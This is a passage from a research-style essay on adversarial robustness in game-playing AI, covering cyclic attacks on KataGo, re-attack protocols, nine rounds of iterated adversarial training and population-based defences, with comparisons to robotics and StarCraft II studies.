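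A pair establishes the cause of an error in one position. It doesn't show how many other rings the network would misjudge, and, as with any other position, a developer who trains on the pair can no longer use it as evidence.

### What changed inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also studied how the correction changed the network. They compared nine versions of KataGo from before and after the correction. The two latest had trained on ring positions. They gave each version the same board positions, without search, and recorded the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

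The seven uncorrected versions differed only moderately from one another. The two corrected versions differed little from them in the early layers, but markedly starting around layer 21. In layer 26, two or three channels had changed across the entire board.

The researchers then went back to a single uncorrected network and compared its activations on a ring position and on the matched position with the ring broken. The same channels in layer 26 stood out, though less so in the pair where the ring was safe. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already broken in both positions and the swapped stone didn't affect it.

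So the correction changed the part of the network that reacts to rings, and the change was similar to the effect of breaking the ring. Unlike match results, this is evidence against the possibility that the program passed the test because it had become more cautious everywhere and saved its rings by accident.

The comparison between versions is not evidence that the correction is complete. The differences begin several layers before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues warn that the channels they found may be affected by the problem without being its root cause. Showing that the channels cause the misjudgment would require changing them directly and checking whether the network's estimates change. The comparison also used only a handful of positions. The December 2023 KataGo, with a different design and much more training on rings, still lost to a9, so a network can learn to treat rings differently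 and still misjudge some of them. Repeating the comparison with rings from attackers that the developers had held out would be more informative.

### Building a better suite

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 positions from the continuous attacker's games, trains KataGo on 900 of them and tests it on the other 100. Because the attacker builds nearly the same shape every time, the 100 test positions would be close copies of the training positions. A high score would show that KataGo can recognize the shape when a few other stones have moved.

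The developer should hold out whole families instead. For example, the developer could train only on compact rings and test on large, oblong ones, or train on rings in the corner and test on rings in the centre. This would measure whether the correction generalizes to variants of the same exploit. To measure whether it generalizes to new kinds of exploit, the developer could train on rings and keep everything from the gift attack for the test. There is no strong reason to expect a program to pass that test, but a pass would be much stronger evidence of generalization than another good score on rings.

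It isn't always obvious which attackers belong to the same family. The continuous attacker and the attacker with the oblong ring both started as copies of the retrained attacker from 2023, which was itself a copy of the original, so they may share weaknesses as well as skills. The gift and atari attackers both started from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to capture rings, but the atari attacker ended up capturing them anyway. It is safest to hold out a family only if it is distant in both its ancestry and the mistake it exploits.

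All of these families came from attackers that people happened to train. An automatic search could cover more ground. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for starting situations in which a program does badly, and tests it on TiZero, which plays a football video game. MADRID scores each situation by the program's regret, meaning how much worse the program does from there than a reference player would. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps an archive with room for one situation for each combination of reference player and cell containing the ball. It repeatedly takes a situation from the archive, changes it slightly and measures the regret. If the regret is higher than that of the situation already stored for the same combination, the new situation replaces the old one.

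The cells prevent the search from returning many versions of the worst failure. The comparison with a reference player also helps, because a situation that is hopeless for everyone produces little regret. One of the failures the search found involved the offside rule.

A Go version could sort positions by the ring's size, place on the board and number of liberties, with a much longer search or a human expert as the reference. It would find variety only along the dimensions its designer chose, so an archive sorted by rings would be unlikely to contain the gift attack. It might also collect positions that no real game would reach. Wang and colleagues constructed one such position by hand. Black can always win from it with a simple strategy, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. This is a real weakness in KataGo's play, though an attacker may be unable to exploit it.

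A test item is no longer held out once anyone has trained on it. The gift and continuous attackers were good tests of KataGo until February 2024. After that, they could only show whether the new training had worked. But withholding a known exploit from training leaves the program vulnerable to it for longer. As a compromise, developers could release some families for training at once and keep others back until the corrected network is final. They also need to limit how often they test against the held-out items. If they try twenty versions of a fix and keep the one with the best score, that score will overstate how well the fix works, even though no version trained on the test.

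### Catching old faults

Retired items are still worth running. The original cyclic attacker took a lot of compute to train, but playing a few hundred games with it against a new network requires no training, and checking a stored position takes a single evaluation or a short search. Because the attacker never changes, its results are comparable across networks as long as the search settings stay the same. If a ring weakness that had disappeared came back in a later version, rerunning these items would be the quickest way to notice.

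Old faults can return when developers change the architecture or rebuild the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained their vision transformer without KataGo's collection of special starting positions, which they could not access. They later had Ryan Li, a professional Go player, play two games against the program. In the first, Li chose the Flying Dagger, the opening that Wu had corrected in KataGo years earlier. The program misplayed it, fell far behind and never caught up. For the second game, the team asked Li to avoid that opening, and the program won. Testing the program on a few stored positions from the Flying Dagger could have exposed the weakness before the match.

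## Training a new attacker against the corrected agent

A re-attack trains a new attacker against the corrected agent and can find mistakes that a fixed test doesn't cover. If the new attacker wins often, the correction was too narrow, and the attacker's games show what the correction missed.

### The protocol

1. Record the original attack. Save the attacker's network, its win rate, the search settings of both players and a sample of games. Without these, nobody can tell later whether a new attacker is doing the same thing.
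2. Fix the agent.
3. Play the old attacker against the corrected agent and confirm that it fails. If it still wins, the fix doesn't work even on the known example, and there is no point in training anything new.
4. Freeze the corrected agent, so that every attacker faces the same target.
5. Train new attackers against it from more than one starting point. One might continue from the old attacker, and another might begin from a new network or from a stage before the old attacker had learned its exploit.
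6. Look at the games the new attackers win. The agent may be repeating its old mistake in a new setting or making a different one.
7. Report the win rate together with both players' search budgets and the compute spent on the attack.

Most of the difficulty is in step 5, because the victim has to become harder to beat at the right pace. Tseng and colleagues usually started the victim at a few visits per move and raised the number whenever the attacker won 75% of its games. At high visit counts they waited for 90%, because each increase made training games take much more compute.

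The outcome can depend on this schedule. When the gift attacker went straight from facing 4 visits to facing 8, its win rate dropped and then barely improved, so the team added stages at 5, 6 and 7. Much later, the team moved it from 128 visits to 256 too early, and it did badly until they moved it back. Researchers who gave up at either point could easily have concluded that KataGo had no such weakness.

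Somebody has to look at the games, because a rising win rate in training can come from a loophole in the training set-up. At first in this training run, the software scored any game that reached 900 moves as it stood. The attacker learned to drag games out with long fights over single stones, and it may have been winning games it would have lost if play had continued. The team began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than for an ordinary loss, and the share fell to zero.

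One training run per agent is also not enough to compare two agents. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, reports that agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an attacker trained to beat them. But the study ran the attack only once per defence, so part of the gap could be due to luck in training.

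### Runners that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran an early re-attack on simulated robots. They attacked agents that had learned by self-play to control jointed bodies in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. They tested corrections in You Shall Not Pass, where a human-like runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner was the victim. The attacker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to its network, and was rewarded only at the end of each game.

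An ordinary blocker won just under half of its games against this runner. The attacker won about 87% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, although it did much worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing its opponent's position. The attacker also needed training, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games. A developer who tested the runner only against untrained opponents like these would have missed the weakness.

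The team then corrected the runner in two ways. One version trained only against the attacker, while the other faced either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. The old attacker's win rate fell to around 10% against both versions. The team then trained a new attacker against each version, and these new attackers won at least as often as the old one had against the original runner. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner.

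The retraining seems to have removed one kind of exploit, but the same attack method then produced another that was at least as effective. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), an account of this work, interprets the change of tactics as a sign that the retrained runners are "meaningfully more robust", while allowing that other failures may remain. Gleave and colleagues likewise conclude that the retraining seems to protect against attacks that work by confusing the victim. That is a reasonable reading of how the runner now loses, and tripping the runner is at least closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

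It isn't clear whether the original runner could also be tripped. The new attackers beat it too, but it already fell over when it saw an opponent on the ground, so tripping may not have caused those wins.

Each attacker took about eight hours to train on four processor cores, so developers could run several re-attacks after every correction. In Go, a single re-attack can take more than a thousand V100 GPU-days.

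### The rule against early passing

The first attack that Wang and colleagues found, the passing trick, won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won none of 1,000 games after the fix, which lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. The opponent could not take this territory even if KataGo passed for the rest of the game.

The team then trained a new attacker from random weights against patched versions of KataGo. This cyclic attacker won 95.7% of its 1,052 games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, using a new kind of exploit unrelated to passing. It kept winning when the team switched the patch off, so the weakness existed before the fix. The passing attack had taken only about 20 V100 GPU-days to train, roughly a hundredth of what the cyclic attack took. This may be why training produced the passing attack first,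 and it suggests that an easy exploit can hide a harder one until someone fixes the easy one.

The rule stops every variant of the passing trick, the exploit it was written for, because KataGo can no longer make the losing move. A similar rule wouldn't work for rings, because linking stones into a ring is often good play, and whether the ring needs defending depends on the liberties of all the groups around it. KataGo has to learn to judge this, so its corrections for rings came from training.

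### Three corrected versions of KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained the original cyclic attacker against corrected networks for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, about half as much as its original training. The attacker then won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, using a variant of the ring attack.

By December 2023, KataGo's total training on ring positions had more than doubled. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against this version from different starting points, and each attacker learned a different kind of exploit.

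The continuous attacker started as a copy of the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings. In a game on *Positional adversarial training*, the attacker finishes the group inside the ring at move 122. KataGo has its last chance to escape at move 210 and loses the ring seven moves later. This attacker built nearly the same inner shape in every game, so the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that worked.

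To encourage exploration, the team started the gift attacker from an early version of the original attacker that could not yet capture rings. The gift attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman. It used a new method, completing a second eye while the superko rule stops KataGo from recapturing after giving away two stones. This saves a group that should have died.

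KataGo had the information it needed to avoid this. It had trained under the superko rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

The two attackers also require different defences. Capturing the group inside the ring stops both the continuous attacker and the original one. Against the gift attacker, KataGo only has to keep its two stones, for example by connecting them to the rest of its group. A player who had learned to deal with rings would still not know how to defend against gifts, which is a good reason to call the gift attack a new kind of exploit rather than a variant.

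After David Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training, the team attacked the May 2024 network. They took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 V100 GPU-days. The resulting "big attacker" won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits using another variant of the attack, which captures larger, oblong rings. In one game, KataGo's move 198 completes the ring and also makes it impossible to save. The attacker's win rate was still rising when the team stopped training because games against a victim with more search had come to require too much compute.

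The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat, because the big attacker also did better than the continuous attacker against the December 2023 network at high search settings. It did so although it had never trained against that network and its final stage of training was less than a third as long. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous attacker lost time to a slow training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow shape that was hard to improve. So the 65% partly reflects how that one training run went. The big attacker succeeded with a quite different ring, which also weakens the suspicion that few shapes still worked against the December network.

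### How the starting point affects the result

These are the re-attacks on KataGo, along with one on a Go program with a different kind of network:

| Corrected agent | Attacker's starting point | Win rate | Victim's visits | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing rule | Random weights | 95.7% | 4,096 | Rings (new kind) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic attacker | 47% | 4,096 | Rings (variant) |
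| KataGo, December 2023 | Attacker from the May 2023 test | 65% | 4,096 | Rings (variant) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early version, before it captured rings | 91% | 512 | Gift (new kind) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attacker from the May 2023 test | 75% | 4,096 | Rings (variant) |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker | 78% | 65,536 | Rings (variant) |

Every attacker that could already capture rings kept doing so. An old attacker is therefore a good starting point for testing whether a fix covers variants of the ring attack, but a poor one for finding new kinds of exploit. Both new kinds came from attackers that had not yet learned a working ring attack. Starting from an early attacker does not guarantee a new kind of exploit, though, since the atari attacker still captured rings.

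The team also tried starting an attacker as a copy of the KataGo network it was meant to beat. This requires access to the network's weights, which their attackers normally don't have. The copy's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. That run might have succeeded eventually, but other attackers had made clear progress by then. A strong Go player is apparently not a good starting point for learning the strange style of play that beats KataGo.

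Tseng and colleagues report training only one attacker against the May 2024 network, which has the latest correction, and that attacker already captured rings when training began. The old gift attacker no longer beats this network, but nobody has reported training a new gift attacker against it. It is therefore unknown whether the correction covers variants of the gift attack, or whether an attacker with more freedom to explore would find a third kind of exploit.

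In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing stronger, larger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their modified copy of KataGo could not run them without further engineering work. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no new attack on any KataGo network released after May 2024, though someone may have run one without posting a preprint. The published results are therefore weak evidence of how the current KataGo would do against a new attacker.

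### Changing the architecture

One way to correct KataGo is to train it more on rings. Another is to change its network, in the hope that the weakness comes from the network's design. The cyclic attack works against several Go programs besides KataGo, and these programs use, or probably use, convolutional networks. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

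To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers between KataGo's inputs and output layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, which reads the board in patches of two by two points. They trained the program from scratch, using only games it played against itself. At 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best human players, and with twice as many, it won two of its three games against professionals.

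The team then trained the original cyclic attacker further against this program, and the attacker won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. It tends to build small groups inside the ring on a crowded board. In one game on *Vision transformer*, a page of the team's website, the victim captures the group inside its ring at move 255, as an amateur would. But the attacker plays back into the empty space and builds a second inner group, and from move 283 the victim cannot save the ring.

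This shows that programs not built on convolutional layers can also have the ring weakness. Convolution may still contribute to the weakness in KataGo, because two programs can make the same mistake for different reasons. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

The experiment also tested the vision transformer on its own, without training it on KataGo's collection of ring positions. A transformer might learn more from those positions than a convolutional network does, but nobody has reported a re-attack on a transformer trained on them.

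Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. A program that trains only against an opponent of its own strength and style has little incentive to explore unusual positions, and it may learn a way of judging groups that fails when they form rings. This is plausible, but the argument relies on ruling out other causes, and self-play is not the only thing the vision transformer shares with KataGo. It also has the same inputs and output layers and a similar search. A more direct test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it in the same way.

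### A re-attack in StarCraft II

A re-attack can isolate the effect of retraining only if the attack conditions stay the same. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) changed those conditions in a test on the strategy video game StarCraft II. On a small map they designed, the victim controls one soldier and has to kill a computer-controlled soldier. The attacker controls neutral soldiers, which belong to neither side but can affect how the victim behaves.

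The victim won every game without an attacker, but 4% of games with one. The researchers then defended it with PATROL, an existing method that trains an agent against attackers and treats the contest as a two-player game. The defended victim won 82% of its games under attack. After they retrained the attackers, its win rate under attack fell to 38%, although it still won 98% of games without an attacker.

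Peng and colleagues say that the victim's robustness "collapses" against retrained attackers. But they also changed the number of attackers for this test, and their other experiments suggest that more attackers generally do more damage. Some of the drop from 82% to 38% may therefore come from the change in number rather than the retraining. To help separate these effects, one test could retrain the attackers without changing their number, and another could change their number without retraining them.

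PATROL was designed for contests between two agents, so changing the number of attackers is a fair test for anyone who wants to use it more widely, but it is a different test from attacking again under the original conditions. The defended victim also still won far more often than the undefended one had, so calling the result a collapse overstates it.

### Is a frozen victim a fair target?

All of these attackers could practise against their victim as often as they liked, and the victim never learned from its defeats. Few opponents get this advantage in ordinary play. A human player who kept losing rings would soon start watching for them.

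The advantage is easy to state mathematically. Let s be the current position, a the attacker's action and b the victim's. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the victim chooses b, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game then moves to position s′. From the attacker's point of view, the chance of reaching s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

As long as π is fixed, so is P. The victim is then part of the environment, like the layout of a maze, and anything the attacker learns about it remains true. If the victim updates after each defeat, P changes and some of what the attacker has learned goes out of date.

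Gleave and colleagues reply that frozen agents are realistic. In safety-critical uses, developers normally validate a system and then stop training it, because further training could introduce new faults. Anyone with a copy of a program, open-source or commercial, can also practise against it in private.

Attackers can also win some games against programs they have never trained against. The original cyclic attacker trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These low rates suggest that access to the victim matters a great deal, but an attacker that plays ordinary Go at a beginner's level should not win any of these games.

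Routine updates also don't seem to offer much protection. The continuous attacker kept up with each new KataGo network during its training. The updates that helped came later and targeted its attack.

The objection is stronger when someone uses a re-attack to estimate the danger in a particular setting. If a program runs only on its owner's servers and each opponent gets a few games, an exploit that takes millions of practice moves to learn may never appear. But a frozen victim is the right target for judging whether a correction generalizes, because the corrected agent can still have the weakness even if a typical opponent would get too few games to find it.

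Tseng and colleagues suggest that future defences could remove the attacker's advantage by updating the victim while adversaries are still trying to learn an exploit, but they did not test this. Such a defence would be most useful where the developer controls all access to the program and can see the attacker's practice games. It would do little for a downloadable program, since an attacker could practise against a private copy with the updates switched off. Testing the defence would require a different kind of re-attack, in which the attacker faces the whole updating system and both sides keep learning.

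## Many rounds of attack and repair

A successful re-attack gives the developer a new attacker to train against, so the process can start again. Tseng and colleagues ran this process, which they call iterated adversarial training, for nine rounds to see whether working attacks would run out.

### How each round worked

The first victim, v0, was KataGo's June 2022 network, which had never trained on ring positions. The first attacker, a0, was the original cyclic attacker. In round 1, the team trained v0 against a0 to produce v1. They then froze v1 and trained a0 against it to produce a1. Each later round repeated this with the latest victim and attacker, ending with v9 and a9.

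During training, a victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker. The other 82% were ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength. This is a far larger share than in the official KataGo's training, where David Wu started at most a few tenths of a percent of games from ring positions. The victims also played whole games against the attacker instead of starting from hand-picked positions. A victim learns less from each game this way, but nobody needs to understand the exploit to set up the training.

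The team chose the mixture by first retraining v0 on different blends of stored games. When self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, the network often did much worse against its old self. At 95% or more, it was slower to learn to beat the attacker. They settled on 90%. A self-play game provides twice as much data about choosing moves, because KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker. If s is the share of games that are self-play, the share of the data that comes from self-play is

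2s / (2s + (1 − s))

which is about 90% when s is 82%.

The team stopped training a victim when its win rate against the attacker levelled off, which usually happened quickly. At 256 visits, victims soon won more than 95% of their games, but they rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were very weak at ordinary Go. In round 1, the win rate levelled off after 14 V100 GPU-days, but the team continued training to 61 GPU-days, hoping to reach 100%. A victim can also improve at low visit counts while its win rate at a higher count stays level. In round 9, the victim won about 97% of its games at 300 visits throughout the run, but its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%.

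The team had no single rule for when to stop training an attacker, but generally stopped when the attacker won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or had used up a rough training budget. In round 3, for example, they stopped once the attacker won 75% of its training games against a victim with 256 visits. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 made little headway, so v6, v7 and v9 trained against weak opponents. This made the experiment less demanding than nine full rounds would have been.

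### Reading the table of results

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every victim and arranged the results in a table, with a row for each victim and a column for each attacker. This simplified version of the first four rows and columns gives the usual winner when the victim has 16 visits:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
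| v1 | Victim | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| v2 | Victim | Victim | Attacker | Attacker |
| v3 | Victim | Victim | Victim | Attacker |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, pairs each attacker with the victim it trained against, so these cells are re-attacks. The cells just below the diagonal, such as v1 against a0, pair each victim with the attacker it has just trained on, so they are fixed tests on training material. Every repair looks successful in the cells below the diagonal, but none does on the diagonal in these four rows.

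The rest of the table shows whether the two sides were cycling, like the developer in the rock-paper-scissors example. If they were, an old attacker would beat a new victim somewhere in the lower left. But with 16 visits or more, each victim usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest one. In the upper right, new attackers usually beat old victims, so the newer player tends to win on both sides of the diagonal.

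The victims probably kept their old defences because they continued to train on old games. KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent data, and the victims' window was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round. When v9 was training against a8, it was still learning from games against a0. The team had not planned this and did not test a smaller window, so they say only that it likely helped.

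The attackers had longer training runs and a smaller window than the victims, so all their data from one round left the window during the next. Newer attackers still beat victims from earlier rounds. The last attacker, a9, beat every victim from v0 to v9 at 4,096 visits. The weakness it exploited was therefore probably present in KataGo from the start, and nine rounds of repair had not removed it.

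### Attackers from outside the loop

No victim ever trained against a9, which the team trained for longer than most of the earlier attackers. It won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, which is enough to show that v9 was not robust.

If a9 had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret. Each attacker in the loop started as a copy of the one before, so all of them could have missed a weakness that didn't suit their inherited style. An attacker can also get stuck refining a ring that barely works. This probably happened in rounds 5, 6 and 8, since the victims that resisted those attackers all later lost to a9. The loop is also unrealistic in that outsiders would normally see only the finished program and could not practise on the eight versions before it.

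Tseng and colleagues therefore took two validation attackers that had never played against v1 to v8 and trained them against v9. The atari attacker started from the same early version as the gift attacker, and the stall attacker started from the original cyclic attacker. At 512 visits, the atari attacker won 81% of its games and the stall attacker 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's website.

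The nine rounds helped. The original cyclic attacker had won 97% of its games against v0 at 4,096 visits, and neither of the two validation attackers from outside the loop came close to that against v9. With less search, however, v9 lost most of its games against each of them. Someone who saw only their results might also have concluded that v9 was nearly safe at 4,096 visits, but a9 beat it more than half the time at that setting.

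### Differences that matter only to the network

Every attacker in the experiment captured rings, but they built the rings differently. The attacker a1 made a small inner group that was safe in its own right, and a2 made a very large one. Attackers a4 to a6 claimed territory of their own and let the victim come in and cut part of it off, whereas the usual method was to place a group in the victim's area and wait for the victim to surround it. The rings also shifted towards the centre of the board, along one axis with a3 and along the other with a4.

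The inner groups of a7 and a8 contained kos, positions where the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever if the rules allowed it. At first a9 used two kos, but it later replaced them with a small diamond of four stones. In one game against v9 at 65,536 visits, a9 completes the diamond at move 39, and v9 has formed a ring around it by move 80. a9 closes the outer circle at move 193, when the ring is already lost, and captures the ring at move 231.

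The atari attacker's rings are the most elaborate. They include bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. This connection is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the player takes the other. In one game, the attacker threatens these joints from move 217. The victim fills the gaps at moves 218 and 220 to stay connected, which uses up the ring's liberties. The victim makes another mistake at move 222, and the attacker captures everything. The victim could have avoided this by capturing one of the many attacking stones that were a single move from capture.

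The stall attacker passes for the first few moves. In one game, it places its first stone at move 9, and the researchers aren't sure how passing helps it. When the victim plays White, it could win immediately by passing too, because White receives extra points for moving second, but a default setting in KataGo prevents this. Switching the setting off defeats the stall attacker whenever the attacker plays Black, so a developer could present that as a fix. The researchers expect that training with the setting off would have produced another ring attack, but they did not try it.

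After this odd opening, the stall attacker builds an inner group much like the original attacker's. The victims had been training on the original attacker's games since round 1, and v9 reliably beat that attacker, but it still lost 91% of its games at 512 visits to the stall attacker. This result counts against the idea that the rounds work through a list of shapes. Some of what v9 had learned must have been specific to how the old attackers played, such as the order of their moves or the stones elsewhere on the board.

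The researchers think a person who knows how to beat one of the nine attackers in the loop would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the networks had to learn the defence again in each round.

### Training against a whole population

Iterated training adds one new opponent per round, each descended from the last. A developer could instead train an agent against many separate opponents at once. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two small games. Their main agent plays against a population of n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between the main agent and the opponents, with the other side frozen. With a single opponent, the method is essentially ordinary self-play.

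They did re-attack the finished agents independently, by training new attackers from outside the population. They measured robustness by how many training steps an attacker needed to outperform its victim. The victims had trained for 25 million steps, and the attackers could train for up to 50 million. For each setting, the team usually trained five victims and attacked each one three times, which gives some protection against chance results.

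In the first game, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Against agents trained by self-play, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead. Training against a larger population of opponents generally made agents harder to beat, and attackers needed almost twice as many steps against agents trained with 80 opponents. But all 80 opponents have to train for as long as the main agent, so this defence takes 81 times as much training as the main agent alone.

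The advantage also depends on how long the attackers train. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the more robust method. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker is less stable against a self-play agent. Their result therefore supports the claim that population training delays the first successful attack, but not the claim that it reduces the damage a persistent attacker can do.

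In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching its opponent. The researchers protected the player that has to watch, since its opponent can mislead it. Their attacks on this player worked only after they added a channel for messages that have no effect on the game and that an ideal player would ignore. With a population of two opponents, the protected player did about as well under attack as a self-play agent did against its normal opponent. Larger populations, up to 16, brought no clear further benefit.

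Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. They suggest that the population size a developer needs may depend more on the number of strategies in a game than on the number of possible positions. Two small games can't establish this, and the idea would be hard to apply to Go. A person would count capturing a ring as one strategy, but v9 had trained against nine versions of it and still lost to others, so a developer who counted this way might choose far too small a population.

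AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, used a more elaborate population called a league, in which many agents with different objectives played each other. Some of them, the exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the league's main agents, which then trained against them. Exploiters do the same job as the attackers in the nine-round loop. Tseng and colleagues describe such approaches as promising, but neither they nor Czempin and Gleave cite an independent re-attack on the finished AlphaStar. The exploiters' results during training can't replace that test, because v9 also beat every attacker from its own training and then lost to three new ones.

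### A finite list of faults?

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), written soon after people learned to carry out the cyclic attack, describes two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, "just with one or two bugs" that further training could remove. Or it might have "a huge field of miscalibrations", so that someone could always train a new attacker no matter how many faults the developers had fixed.

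One commenter on the essay predicted an especially discouraging version of the second possibility, in which the network cannot recognize rings in general. After losing rings in the top left corner, it learns to avoid making them there. When the attacker switches to the top right, the network learns to avoid rings there but forgets about the top left, and the two sides cycle through the corners forever.

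The nine rounds support part of this prediction. The attackers kept winning with rings of new shapes in new places, but the victims did not forget, perhaps only because their old games stayed in the training data. The repairs also seem to have exposed faults that were already there, rather than each moving the weakness. If each repair had moved it, a9 should have struggled against earlier victims, but it beat all of them. Wu likewise found that KataGo networks from before the gift attack misjudged its positions.

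That is better news for developers, because faults that were there from the start could in principle run out. Tseng and colleagues are cautiously hopeful. They found that defending against any one fixed attacker takes relatively little compute. Training the victims took 282 V100 GPU-days over all nine rounds, while training the attackers took about 18 times as much. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. They also suggest, without having tested either idea, that faster attack methods would help and that policy-space response oracles might too. This existing method trains new agents against a mixture of other agents, and it might discover attacks like the ring by itself.

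Some of the learning also seems to have carried over to attackers the victims had never met. From v0 to v4, the victims became steadily better at beating the continuous attacker, which was not used in the loop. The improvement stopped after v4, but there was little left to gain, since the continuous attacker won only 5% of its games against v9. The official KataGo also learned to resist the continuous attacker faster than it had learned to resist the original one. Its earlier training on rings may have helped, though the share of ring positions in its training had also grown by then.

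The fact that each defence took little compute can also support the pessimistic view. A victim can beat one frozen attacker by learning just enough to disrupt that attacker's routine, without learning to handle rings in general. If that is all the victims learned, each repair took little compute because it was narrow. The stall attacker's success with a familiar ring suggests that the repairs were narrow. The number of faults could then be finite but still far too large to fix them all, particularly if each one takes hundreds of GPU-days to find.

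Wu's explanation of the weakness suggests how both sides could be partly right. In a comment on the essay, he argues that counting a ring's liberties correctly probably requires a more complicated method than the one KataGo learned. He estimates that the large rings that expose the difference occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary training does little to make the network devote capacity to the better method. On this account, a single fault causes many symptoms, and training on enough varied examples might teach the network the better method and remove many of them at once. Wu also reported that, two months into the official correction, some kinds of ring were harder for the network to learn than others. This suggests that it was still learning them case by case, as v9 seems to have done.

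A more direct test would train new validation attackers, all with the same budget, against each of the nine victims. If there are few enough faults to fix them all, the attackers' win rates should fall from v1 to v9. If each repair covers only a tiny part of the weakness, the win rates should stay roughly level. Tseng and colleagues trained their validation attackers only against v9, so their results show how vulnerable the victim was after nine rounds, but not how its vulnerability changed over those rounds.

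## How attacker effort and test settings change the result

In the nine-round experiment, the last attacker, a9, beat even the victims that had resisted the weak attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8. A low win rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the victim is strong or the attacker is weak. The win rate also depends on how long the victim thinks, how large the board is and which of KataGo's options the researchers leave on.

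### Attackers that get stuck

Tseng and colleagues gave a victim more search whenever its attacker was doing well, so the search level an attacker reached in training is a rough measure of its progress:

| Attacker | New training (V100 GPU-days) | Most victim visits reached in training |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 238 | 1,024 |
| a2 | 439 | 1,024 |
| a3 | 273 | 256 |
| a4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| a5 | 862 | 32 |
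| a6 | 304 | 16 |
| a7 | 491 | 64 |
| a8 | 308 | 16 |
| a9 | 1,005 | 512 |

The attacker that used the least compute, a1, got as far as any other. a5 used 3.6 times as much compute but never got past 32 visits. Later victims had learned more defences, which may explain some of the slowdown, but a9 then reached 512 visits against the victim with the most training.

Win rates rose faster in round 9 than in rounds 5, 6 and 8, so v5, v6 and v8 may take longer to attack. Tseng and colleagues think it equally plausible that training is path-dependent, meaning that the result depends on where an attacker starts and which opponents it trains against. The wins by a9 show that the earlier victims had the weakness too, but not that they could be beaten with as little training as v9, because a9 had inherited the training of the eight attackers before it.

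The order of opponents mattered a lot in round 4. The team first trained a4 against an unfinished version of v4, then against the finished v4 with 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and didn't seem to be improving. After more training against the unfinished version, a4 still won only 5% when it returned to the finished one. The team then lowered the finished v4 to 4 visits, and from there a4 progressed to playing against 256. The team suspects that starting at 4 visits would have saved 420 V100 GPU-days. As with the gift attacker, stopping early would have made the victim look safer than it was.

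Stopping training early is another risk. The team planned to end a7's training after 200 million steps, but its win rate began to climb noticeably faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high search settings.

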